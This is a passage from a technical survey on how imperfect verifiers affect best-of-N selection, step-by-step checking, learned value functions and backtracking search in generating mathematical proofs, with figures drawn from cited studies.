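| 2 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 28% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 95% | 11.6% |

Verifiers of mathematical prose may often be closer to the right-hand column. They look for errors and give a high score when they find none, so a proof with a subtle flaw scores as well as a correct one. Once a few of the sampled proofs have no obvious error, sampling more doesn't help.

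Dorner and colleagues also proved that one cannot, in general, extrapolate a verifier's accuracy to larger numbers of samples. If its accuracy levels off below 100%, another verifier's accuracy can match it as closely as one likes up to any chosen number of samples and then either rise to 100% or fall to zero.

They checked the formulas by sampling 1,000 answers to each of a few grade-school questions, with Qwen and Llama models as generators and verifiers, and the predictions were accurate. On one question, best-of-*N* accuracy was nearly the same with every verifier up to three samples and diverged after that. On the full test set, a 4-billion-parameter verifier likewise matched a 32-billion-parameter one with few samples and fell behind with more.

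Accuracy can even decline as the verifier chooses among more solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced the grade-school set GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a verifier with 6 billion parameters choose among sampled solutions. Its results improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then got worse. They suggested that a larger sample is more likely to contain solutions that fool the verifier. Dorner and colleagues proved that best-of-*N* can't get worse as *N* grows if the ROC curve only ever bends downwards, so the very highest scores must have been less reliable than slightly lower ones on at least some problems. Taking a vote among the three to five highest-scoring solutions out of 100 worked better than choosing the top one, but a system can't vote on proofs in this way.

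### Moving along the curve

A strict threshold is valuable when a wrong acceptance ends the search. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports an audit of verifiers on 300 olympiad proofs, deliberately chosen to include many hard cases. The verifiers accepted about 1% of wrong proofs when all 16 verdicts had to be favourable, but 17% when 14 were enough. The looser rule let in one wrong proof for every correct proof it recovered. An independent jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs accepted during the search, a precision of 92%, although with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be as low as about 77%.

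A threshold set to avoid rejecting correct proofs may do little to identify them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an experiment on solutions to Putnam problems, with thresholds chosen to reject at most about 5% of valid solutions. Under plain voting, at least two of the 100 valid solutions used to set the threshold had received 16 rejections in 16 votes, so the rule had to accept everything, including all 58 flawed solutions in the test. A second method, which took 16 votes on each alleged error instead of on the whole solution, rejected 45 of the 58 flawed solutions and only two of 50 valid ones.

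This is a large improvement, but the method's *a*/*w* is still about 4. If 5% of the candidates were correct, 18% of the accepted ones would be. The method would be useful for discarding bad proofs before an expert reads the rest, but it would not replace the expert.

More verdicts help selection only if they raise *a*/*w*. Iyengar compared one verdict with a majority of nine, drawing each verdict from a randomly chosen judge in a pool of eight language models. On MATH problems, the majority accepted slightly more correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), so the ratio fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and accuracy with 64 samples rose by 4.8 percentage points.

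### Choosing among candidate proofs

Most of this evidence comes from problems with final answers or from programs. Direct tests on proofs are small because people have to grade every candidate proof.

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers on about 20,900 proofs. Most labels came from agreement between language models, and people checked a sample. The team tested selection on 18 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, with 48 candidate proofs for each. Two undergraduates graded all 864 proofs, and a third settled disagreements. The 8-billion-parameter verifier chose better proofs than the model it was trained from and was competitive with proprietary judges. Small differences between verifiers are weak evidence that one is better, because there were only 18 problems and candidates for the same problem share its difficulty.

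On a separate set of 238 proofs, training raised this verifier's accuracy from 71.6% to 76.8%. A breakdown by type of error implies that its acceptance of wrong proofs fell from about 56% to 43%, while its acceptance of correct ones stayed near 90%. The resulting *a*/*w* of about 2 is enough to improve a ranking, but if one proof in 20 were correct, only 10% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

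Mahdavi and colleagues tested proof selection on 60 problems with eight proofs each and 29 problems with 16 proofs each. Only 14 of the 29 problems had a correct proof among the candidates, so even a perfect verifier would have succeeded on only 48% of them. Averaging more verdicts per proof helped up to 32 verdicts, but not beyond that.

Researchers disagree about whether comparing proofs in pairs is better than scoring them separately. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues found in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) that comparison worked better. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues found the opposite in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). Mahdavi and colleagues tried both methods on data from both papers and found no consistent winner.

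A knockout tournament can reduce 256 candidate proofs to 16, after which the verifier judges each remaining proof 32 times. This takes about 750 model calls in total, compared with 8,192 for judging every proof 32 times. On one olympiad problem at the edge of the generator's ability, this method returned a correct proof half the time, whereas a simpler baseline never did.

A verifier's accuracy on proofs from different problems and models is a poor guide to how well it picks a correct proof of a given problem. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a trivial rule that calls a proof wrong if the problem mentions a triangle, and otherwise calls it correct only if the text contains a row of three dashes. The rule judged 65% of the proofs in one benchmark correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did, because models often fail at geometry and the strongest ones often separate sections with dashes. But it can't help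 choose between two proofs of the same triangle problem, because it calls both wrong.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured this effect on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring response achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. In a test with two responses per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised that share from 21% to 61%, partly because separate scores often tied.

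### Right answers that aren't proofs

Judging solutions only by their final answers overstates coverage. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions with correct final answers for skipped reasoning, unjustified assumptions, misunderstood concepts and calculation errors that happened to cancel, ignoring minor slips. The problems came from MATH, Omni-MATH and the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers.

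Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether measured by right answers or by sound solutions. But the gap between the two measures persisted, so sampling more did not remove the flawed solutions. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning was higher on harder problems. It was also much higher when a problem counted as solved if *any* sample had the right answer than when a reward model chose the sample. Best-of-*N* was therefore closer to the best achievable result than it appeared when only answers were checked, because many of the right answers it failed to choose had flawed reasoning.

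If 10% of samples have the right answer and half of those have sound reasoning, a set of 20 samples has an 88% chance of containing at least one right answer but only a 64% chance of containing at least one sound solution. The study didn't include models that reason at length before answering, so its rates may not apply to current generators. Guo and colleagues did test such models and found sound reasoning behind only about half of the right answers.

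### Checking what candidates have in common

A verifier can help select a solution by checking individual claims instead of whole candidates. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) list the claims that different candidates assert or deny, and check those most likely to change the choice. One check can support some candidates and count against others. In an idealised case, 64 candidates represent every combination of answers to six yes-or-no questions. Six checks of individual claims identify the correct candidate, whereas checking whole candidates takes 60 checks to exceed a 95% chance of finding it.

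They tested the method on questions about medical images, with 16 candidate answers per question. Depending on the dataset, between 62% and 82% of questions had a correct answer among the candidates. The method improved selection on some datasets, but not consistently. It might suit proofs in one respect, because many candidate proofs of the same theorem rely on the same lemma. If that lemma is false, one careful check rules them all out. But a proof can fail at any step, so verifying the shared claims isn't enough to accept one.

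### No experiment varies length

None of these selection experiments varies the length of solutions while holding the problem's difficulty fixed. Wang and colleagues compare easier and harder problem sets, which differ in much besides length. Mahdavi and colleagues removed proofs longer than 10,000 tokens, all of which were incorrect. The measured values of *a* and *w* therefore apply only to solutions about as long as those tested, and there is no established way to extend them to longer proofs. One can expect *a* to fall with length, but *w* could rise or fall.

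Mahdavi and colleagues provide a hint about *a*. They had a model split each proof into steps, judge each step, and accept the proof only if every step passed. Precision was higher than when the model judged whole proofs, but it accepted far fewer correct proofs, and its overall accuracy fell.

Length can also bias the choice between candidates for a single theorem. Suppose a correct proof takes 100 steps, and the verifier has *f* = 1% and *m* = 10%. The verifier accepts the correct proof 37% of the time and a 100-step proof with one flaw 3.7% of the time, so *a*/*w* is about 10. If the wrong candidates skip the hard part and have only 30 steps, with one flaw each, the verifier accepts them 7.5% of the time. The ratio falls to about 5 because the verifier has fewer correct steps to reject by mistake in a short wrong proof.

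## Checking each step while the solution is being written

Checking only finished proofs wastes most of what the generator writes. Suppose the generator makes a mistake on *e* = 1% of steps and the verifier flags *f* = 0.1% of correct ones. A sampled proof of *n* steps is correct and accepted with probability $[(1-e)(1-f)]^n$, so getting one such proof takes about 3 samples at 100 steps and about 63,000 at 1,000.

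Checking each step as soon as the generator writes it takes less compute. If the verifier flags a step, the system discards only that step and draws another. The table shows how many steps the generator writes for each correct proof accepted, at an assumed miss rate of *m* = 10%.

| Method | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Check finished proofs | 300 | 63 million |
| Abandon a proof at the first flagged step | 190 | 6.3 million |
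| Redraw the flagged step | 110 | 2,800 |

With redrawing, the number of draws needed for a *finished* proof grows in proportion to its length. The verifier passes about 99% of the steps it checks, so a finished 1,000-step proof takes about 1,010 draws. The figure in the table is higher because only 36% of these finished proofs are correct.

Whole-proof checking gives the same 36% precision. If errors are independent, redrawing a flagged step and restarting the whole proof are equally precise, because both end with *n* steps that all passed. Redrawing therefore saves samples but still requires *em* to be below about δ/*n*. If *m* is too high for the length, the number of draws per correct proof again grows exponentially. At 10,000 steps, a finished proof would take about 10,100 draws, but only one finished proof in 24,000 would be correct.

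### One hard step

This calculation assumes the same *e* for every step, but most proofs have a few steps that the generator finds much harder than the rest. Suppose it gets one of them right only 5% of the time. The system resamples this step until a version passes, and with the same verifier, that version is correct only 34% of the time. This is the resampling ceiling applied to a single step. The other 99 steps of a 100-step proof are all correct 90% of the time, so the hard step is more likely to be wrong than the other 99 are to contain any error. Making the hard step 95% reliable would require an *m* of 0.28%.

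### How many labelled solutions a verifier needs

Can a verifier this accurate be learned from examples? Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, start with a fixed collection of |*H*| candidate verifiers and assume that one of them is perfect. The learner sees randomly drawn solutions, each labelled with its first wrong step if it has one, and picks any candidate that agrees with every label. With probability at least 1 − δ, this candidate misjudges at most a fraction ε of new solutions of the same kind, provided the number of labelled solutions is at least

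$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

A candidate that misjudges more than a fraction ε of solutions matches the labels on *N* randomly drawn solutions with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. There are at most |*H*| such candidates, so the probability that any of them matches all *N* labels is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For about a million candidates (2²⁰), with ε and δ both 1%, about 1,850 labelled solutions are enough.

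The number of steps doesn't appear in this formula, even though ε is an error rate for whole solutions. At 100 steps, a 1% error rate per solution corresponds to roughly 0.01% per step. Longer solutions need no extra examples because each one tests a candidate more strictly. To agree with the label, the candidate has to judge every step correctly up to the first wrong one. Longer solutions do take people more work to label. For infinite collections, the number of examples grows with length, but only as the logarithm of *n*.

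This guarantee holds only for solutions drawn in the same way as the training examples. Redrawing breaks that condition because the generator replaces each step the verifier flags until something passes, so the verifier soon has to check many solutions unlike its training examples. Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter goal, a verifier that on most problems accepts no wrong solution, whatever the generator produces. The number of examples needed still grows only with log |*H*| if each problem has only a few correct solutions and an expert supplies them all. But if a problem can have many correct solutions and the learner sees just one, the number can grow in proportion to |*H*|. For the collection above, that means about a million examples instead of a few thousand. Mathematical prose falls under the second case, because authors can word the same proof in many ways.

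Real verifiers come from far larger collections. A network with a billion 16-bit weights is one of 2 to the power of 16 billion candidates, so even ln |*H*| is about 11 billion. Neural networks learn from much less data than such worst-case formulas require, so the exact numbers matter little. The gap between log |*H*| and |*H*| matters more, because it suggests that perfect soundness is a different kind of requirement from high accuracy.

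### A budget for misses

*Verify to Amplify*, a 2026 paper by largely the same team, drops the assumption that solutions come from a fixed source. The verifier judges one solution after another, and an expert reveals the first wrong step after each verdict. Solutions can come in any order, and the generator may write them in response to earlier verdicts. Since they don't assume a fixed source, Balcan and colleagues count the verifier's total mistakes. The verifier makes a *soundness mistake* when it places the first error too late or misses it, and a *completeness mistake* when it places the error too early.

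A learner that follows the majority of the surviving candidates makes at most log₂ |*H*| mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. For a million candidates, that is 20. A learner that must never make a soundness mistake has to flag a step whenever any surviving candidate flags it, so it may make |*H*| − 1 mistakes before it finds the perfect verifier.

One collection of verifiers forces the cautious learner to make that many mistakes. Each verifier in it rejects exactly one solution and accepts all others. The cautious learner has to reject every new solution, and each time it finds that the solution was correct, it eliminates only one verifier. A learner allowed one soundness mistake does far better, because it can accept every solution until it accepts the one bad solution, and that mistake identifies the perfect verifier.

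Allowing a few soundness mistakes can prevent many false rejections for other collections too. The table gives the upper limit on the best learner's total mistakes for any collection of 2²⁰ candidates.

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Total mistakes, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 19 or more | 20 |

For infinite collections, the change can be more abrupt. In one geometric example in *d* dimensions, the total is unbounded until the budget reaches *d* − 1, and then it drops to *d* − 1.

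### A wrapper around a weak generator

Balcan and colleagues then use such a verifier to control a weak generator. They assume that on most problems, whenever all steps so far are correct, the generator has at least a probability α of writing a correct next step. For a single generator, the resulting system, called a wrapper, works as follows:

1. The generator proposes a next step, and the verifier judges it.
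2. If the step passes, the system keeps it and moves on to the next one.
3. If the verifier flags it, the generator tries again, up to (1/α) ln(*n*/δ) times.
4. If every attempt fails, the system answers "I don't know".

The limit on attempts per step also comes from the δ/*n* rule, applied here to the chance that the generator gets every attempt at a step wrong. For *R* attempts, that chance is at most $(1-\alpha)^R$, and it has to be below δ/*n* at each of *n* steps. With α = 20% and δ = 5%, the limit is about 38 attempts per step at 100 steps and 50 at 1,000. Without a verifier, a generator with a 20% chance of getting each step right would write a correct 100-step solution about once in 10⁷⁰ tries.

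With several generators, only one needs to have a chance of α at each step, and it can be a different one each time. One might be good at calculus and another at induction.

The verifier learns while the wrapper runs on training problems. An expert labels the candidate steps, and the verifier updates after its first mistake on a problem. The best of the resulting versions is then selected on a fresh set of problems. The main theorem limits how often the finished system returns a wrong solution and how often it abstains. These two error rates are in the same ratio as the learner's limits on soundness and completeness mistakes. For example, if the learner makes at most one soundness mistake and at most 99 completeness mistakes, a total error of 10% means wrong solutions on only 0.1% of problems.

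The number of training problems in the theorem doesn't depend on *n*, but the number of expert labels grows as *n* log *n*, or about 13-fold from 100 steps to 1,000. The mistake limits may also depend indirectly on length. One of the paper's examples has a candidate verifier for every *n*-bit string, so |*H*| = 2ⁿ and the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *n*.

The assumption about α is strong because it has to hold after every correct beginning that the generator can produce, so no sequence of correct steps can lead to a dead end. Balcan and colleagues say the assumption fits best when the expert checks for progress as well as logic. Proofs often begin with true statements that turn out to be useless, and a verifier that checks only correctness would pass them all. The paper has no experiments, and its learning algorithms may be too slow to run in practice.

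### Training on a perfect verifier's transcripts

Balcan and colleagues prove that an easier way to train a verifier can fail. In this method, a model learns to imitate a human expert's verdicts from recordings of the expert working with a generator. An expert who verifies perfectly never rejects a correct step, so the recordings contain no examples of how the generator reacts to such a rejection.

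The proof uses a generator that changes its behaviour after a false rejection and then proposes one particular wrong step half the time. In normal operation, this step is one of so many possible steps that the recordings probably don't include it. If the trained verifier rejects most steps it has never seen, it rejects many correct ones. If it accepts most of them, it still eventually rejects a correct step, after which the generator proposes that wrong step and the verifier accepts it.

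After *t* training sessions, a verifier that is trained by imitation and keeps false rejections rare can have a soundness error of order *d*/*t*, where *d* measures the complexity of the collection of verifiers. A verifier that trains on the consequences of its own verdicts has an error of about 1/*t*. If *d* is 1,000, the imitating verifier may need roughly 1,000 times as many sessions to be equally sound.

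This generator is contrived, but a language model told that its correct step is wrong may well replace it with a worse one. In the redrawing calculation, a false rejection does little harm because the next draw is assumed to be as good as the last. If false rejections make later draws worse, *f* affects precision as well as the amount of computation.

### Choosing steps by their prospects

Dead ends are a reason to judge a step by where it leads as well as by whether it is correct. Suppose a proof has two possible openings, both correct and equally likely to be generated. The generator completes the proof correctly 80% of the time after the first opening and 1% of the time after the second, so 99% of its correct proofs use the first. A system that checks only correctness would still choose the second opening half the time.

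Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse systems that choose steps with a value function. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the generator writes solution *y*, and let *r*(*y*) be a final reward, 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They want to sample from the distribution

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi(y)\,r(y),$$

which one could also get, very slowly, by sampling whole solutions and discarding the wrong ones. The value *V* of a partial solution is the average final reward if the generator continues from there. *Action-level sampling* then chooses each next step with probability proportional to

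$$\pi(\text{step}\mid\text{steps so far})\times V(\text{steps so far, plus this one}).$$

In the example, this rule chooses the first opening 99% of the time. If the values are exact, it samples exactly from π\*, never finishes a wrong solution, and takes an amount of computation proportional to *n*. But exact values are usually too hard to compute, so in practice *V* is a learned estimate, such as the score of a PRM trained on sampled continuations.

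### How small errors in value accumulate

Rohatgi and colleagues use a three-letter alphabet to show how errors in these estimates build up. The generator writes *n* letters, each *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and a string is correct if it contains no *c*. The target distribution is therefore uniform over strings of *a* and *b*. Suppose the value estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is *a*, and exact otherwise.

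Action-level sampling then chooses *a* slightly too often, with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of one half. Over *n* letters, the average number of *a*'s rises by about ε*n*/4, while its standard deviation is about √*n*/2. The shift is therefore about ε√*n*/2 standard deviations, which grows without limit as strings get longer. With ε = 10%, the *total variation distance* between the output and target distributions (the largest difference between their probabilities for any event) is about 19% at 100 letters, 55% at 1,000 and 98% at 10,000. To keep this distance below 5%, ε must be at most 2.5% at 100 letters and 0.8% at 1,000.

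*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a matching upper bound for samplers that never backtrack. The total variation distance is at most a constant times the square root of the sum of the squared errors at each step, which is of order ε√*n* if every step has error ε. The tolerable error per step therefore shrinks as 1/√*n*, more slowly than δ/*n*. However, the constant grows exponentially with the range of the logarithm of the reward, so the bound is useless if wrong proofs get a reward of zero.

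The error in the three-letter example doesn't matter to someone who wants any valid proof of a theorem, because every string the sampler produces is still correct and the error affects only how often each one appears. A second example is closer to what can go wrong in a proof. The verifier's scores are accurate but one step late, so they never reflect the newest step. Action-level sampling then gets no help in choosing that step and does no better than the unguided generator. A system that could go back would still be able to use the score when it arrives one step later.

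Errors build up only when scores are inconsistent with one another. In an exact value function, the score of a partial solution equals the average score of its possible continuations. If estimated scores also have this property, the final error is no larger than the error in the scores. The usual training of a PRM does not enforce this property.

### A random walk that can delete steps

Rohatgi and colleagues correct for inconsistent scores with an algorithm called VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It changes action-level sampling in only one respect, which is that it can delete the latest step:

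1. Start with an empty solution.
2. Give each possible next step the weight that action-level sampling would give it. Give the option of deleting the latest step a weight equal to the current partial solution's own score.
3. With probability one half, do nothing. Otherwise choose one of the options at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of moves. If the walk is then at a finished solution, return it. If not, start again.

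A finished solution gets its true final reward in place of an estimated score. (The idle moves in step 3 are there only for the mathematical analysis.)

Suppose the verifier gives the current partial solution a score of 0.4, but its continuations average only 0.1. When the walk moves, it deletes the latest step with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. The walk is therefore likely to undo a step that the verifier overrated once the step's continuations score lower than the step did.

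The intermediate scores do not affect which finished solutions the walk visits most in the long run. The weights make the walk move between any two neighbouring partial solutions equally often in each direction, so the long-run share of time it spends at a finished solution *y* is proportional to π(*y*)*r*(*y*), which contains no estimated score. Errors in the scores only change how quickly the walk approaches these long-run proportions.

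If every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, a run needs on the order of $n^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves, ignoring logarithms, to get close to the target. A 10% error therefore multiplies the running time by about 1.5, and a factor-of-two error multiplies it by 16, regardless of length. By contrast, action-level sampling needs scores that become more accurate as *n* grows.

When the scores are perfect, the walk is as likely to add a step as to delete one, so it still takes about *n*² moves to cover a distance of *n*. A run may also end at an unfinished solution. The theorem guarantees only about a 1 in 900 chance of a finished one at 100 steps with ε = 10%, and restarting until one appears raises the total to order *n*³. Making the walk spend more time at finished solutions brings the total back to *n*². The method generalises Sinclair and Jerrum's 1989 random walk, and *Caterpillar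 of Thoughts* (2026) shows that the method is a special case of a broader family of walks that can rewind.

### The final reward has to be exact

VGB is an exception to the rule that a verifier must become more reliable as solutions get longer, but it requires an exact final reward. Such a reward exists for a program with a complete set of tests, or for a proof in a formal language. For a proof in ordinary prose, it would be a perfect verdict on the whole proof, and anyone who had that would not need a learned verifier to decide whether to trust the proof.

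If a learned verifier's verdict replaces the final reward, the walk converges to the solutions that the verifier accepts. Backtracking, like redrawing, can then find an accepted proof with far fewer samples than drawing whole proofs until one passes, but its precision is at best the same.

The condition on intermediate scores is also demanding because the errors are relative. If ε is 10%, a partial solution with a true value of 0.001 needs a score between about 0.0009 and 0.0011. A partial solution that can't lead to a correct answer must get a score of exactly zero.

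A second theorem by Rohatgi and colleagues needs weaker assumptions. The relative errors need only be small on average over the beginnings of solutions drawn from the target distribution, and the final reward needn't be exact. But the number of moves in the bound rises to order *n*⁵, and the guarantee is much weaker: most correct solutions keep at least a certain fraction of the probability they should have. At 100 steps, with ε = 10% and a 5% allowance for exceptions, that fraction is about 1 in 116,000. The researchers didn't try to optimise the dependence on *n*, so the true behaviour may be much better.

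They also show that several more familiar measures of accuracy are not enough for any efficient algorithm, including a limit on the absolute error in the scores and a low mean squared error in their logarithms. A PRM can therefore do well on standard measures and still not meet the assumptions of either theorem.

*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) extends backtracking to models that generate images or robot trajectories by gradually removing noise. The sampler can add noise back to revisit an earlier stage, and errors in the intermediate scores again slow it down without changing its target distribution. Because it tends to keep moving in the same direction, it reaches its first finished sample after a number of updates proportional to the number of stages. That sample need not follow the target distribution, and the bound on the time to approach the target still grows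 with the square of the number of stages. The convergence theorem assumes that every output has a reward above some fixed minimum, so it does not apply when wrong proofs receive a reward of zero.

### Experiments with backtracking

So far, the experiments are small and none involves mathematical solutions. Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on several tasks, most of them with a trained value function:

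- On the three-letter task, VGB stayed closer to the target than action-level sampling did, and its advantage grew with length.
- On strings of 32 brackets that have to balance, they compared it with methods that sample several blocks of text and keep a promising one. With a similar number of calls to the generator, no setting of those methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.
- With Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, they generated test cases for a simple Python function. VGB reproduced the right mix of lengths better, with an error of 70 against 92, but was no better on the mix of data types or the number of distinct cases.
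- The same model wrote 32-token sentences without the letter "e". Here a simple formula took the place of a trained value function. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, found VGB's sentences more coherent.

Most of these gains require extra computation. The code also stopped each walk at the first finished solution, which is faster than the algorithm in the theorem but can bias the output. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts the method to models that can erase a token anywhere in the text, which lets them fix an early mistake without deleting everything after it. It lists the cost of training good verifiers for long sequences as a key limitation and leaves the GSM8K and MATH problem sets to future work.

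### When search discards every good path

*Beam search*, the usual way to guide a generator, is simpler than VGB and cannot backtrack. It keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each in several ways, and keeps only the highest-scoring extensions. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared it with plain repeated sampling on grade-school and competition problems. They used two 7-billion-parameter generators and two kinds of verifier, a value model and a PRM, and measured coverage by checking final answers.

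Search was ahead with one finished solution and behind with 32. The table shows its lead in percentage points on MATH problems, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the generator.

| Verifier and problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Value model, hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Value model, hardest level, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 |
| PRM, easiest level | +8.5 | −11.6 |
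| PRM, hardest level | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The comparison even favours search, which generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept. But coverage doesn't measure whether a system can pick the right solution out of 32. If a system has to return a single solution and can't check it, the first column is more relevant.

Yu and colleagues traced most of the failures to the verifier. In 77–89% of the failed searches with the value model, the search at some stage discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. This happened most often when such partial solutions were rare among the candidates, which is also when a search depends most on its verifier. Generating more candidates at each step didn't help and sometimes made matters worse.

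When a system redraws a flagged step, a false rejection only adds one draw. Beam search may never recover a path it wrongly rejects, so the risk builds up with each step. If each selection has a 2% chance of discarding every good path, a good path survives to the end 82% of the time over 10 steps but only 13% over 100. The chance of discarding every good path has to be near δ/*n* per step, as for any other false rejection that ends the attempt.

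Choosing paths at random, with higher-scoring paths more likely to be picked, made a good path more likely to survive. The improvement was about 2 points on grade-school problems and up to 12 points on problems at difficulty levels not seen in training. The generators and verifiers in this study are weak by current standards, and the PRM's training labels were noisy, so a better verifier might delay the point at which repeated sampling overtakes search.

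### Random selection with two scores

More recent evidence also favours random selection over strict ranking. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) give each proposed step two scores: a PRM's estimate of how likely the step is to be correct, and a second model's estimate of how likely the solution is to succeed. The second score helps screen out steps that are correct but make no progress, such as restating the problem. The system multiplies the two scores, raises the product to a chosen power, and uses the result as the probability of accepting the step. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five solutions this way and takes a vote on their answers.

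The table shows percent accuracy for a generator with 1.5 billion parameters and verifiers with 7 billion. The last column is the average over five problem sets, two of them mathematical.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 47.9 |
| 25 samples, vote weighted by PRM score | 80.5 | 43.6 | 59.4 |
| Beam search by step correctness | 77.4 | 38.5 | 46.0 |
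| Beam search by estimated outcome | 80.1 | 43.8 | 58.7 |
| Random selection with both scores | 81.1 | 45.0 | 63.1 |

Beam search guided by step correctness did worse on average than a single unguided sample. Outside the verifier's training domain, it also got worse as its budget grew, starting at about five parallel solutions on OlympiadBench and three on science questions. Fadeeva and colleagues attribute this to overestimation. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to belong to a step the verifier overrated, and a wider search includes more such steps.

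On mathematics, random selection beat the weighted vote by only about one point for a similar amount of generated text, so steering the generator added little beyond checking finished solutions. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes exact scores, and the selection follows the intended distribution exactly only when one of the five proposals passes. All five failed on 46% of steps at the weakest setting and on up to 71% at stronger ones. The solutions averaged 8.4 steps on MATH and 4.6 on OlympiadBench. A version for long proofs would need a way other than voting on answers to choose among finished attempts.
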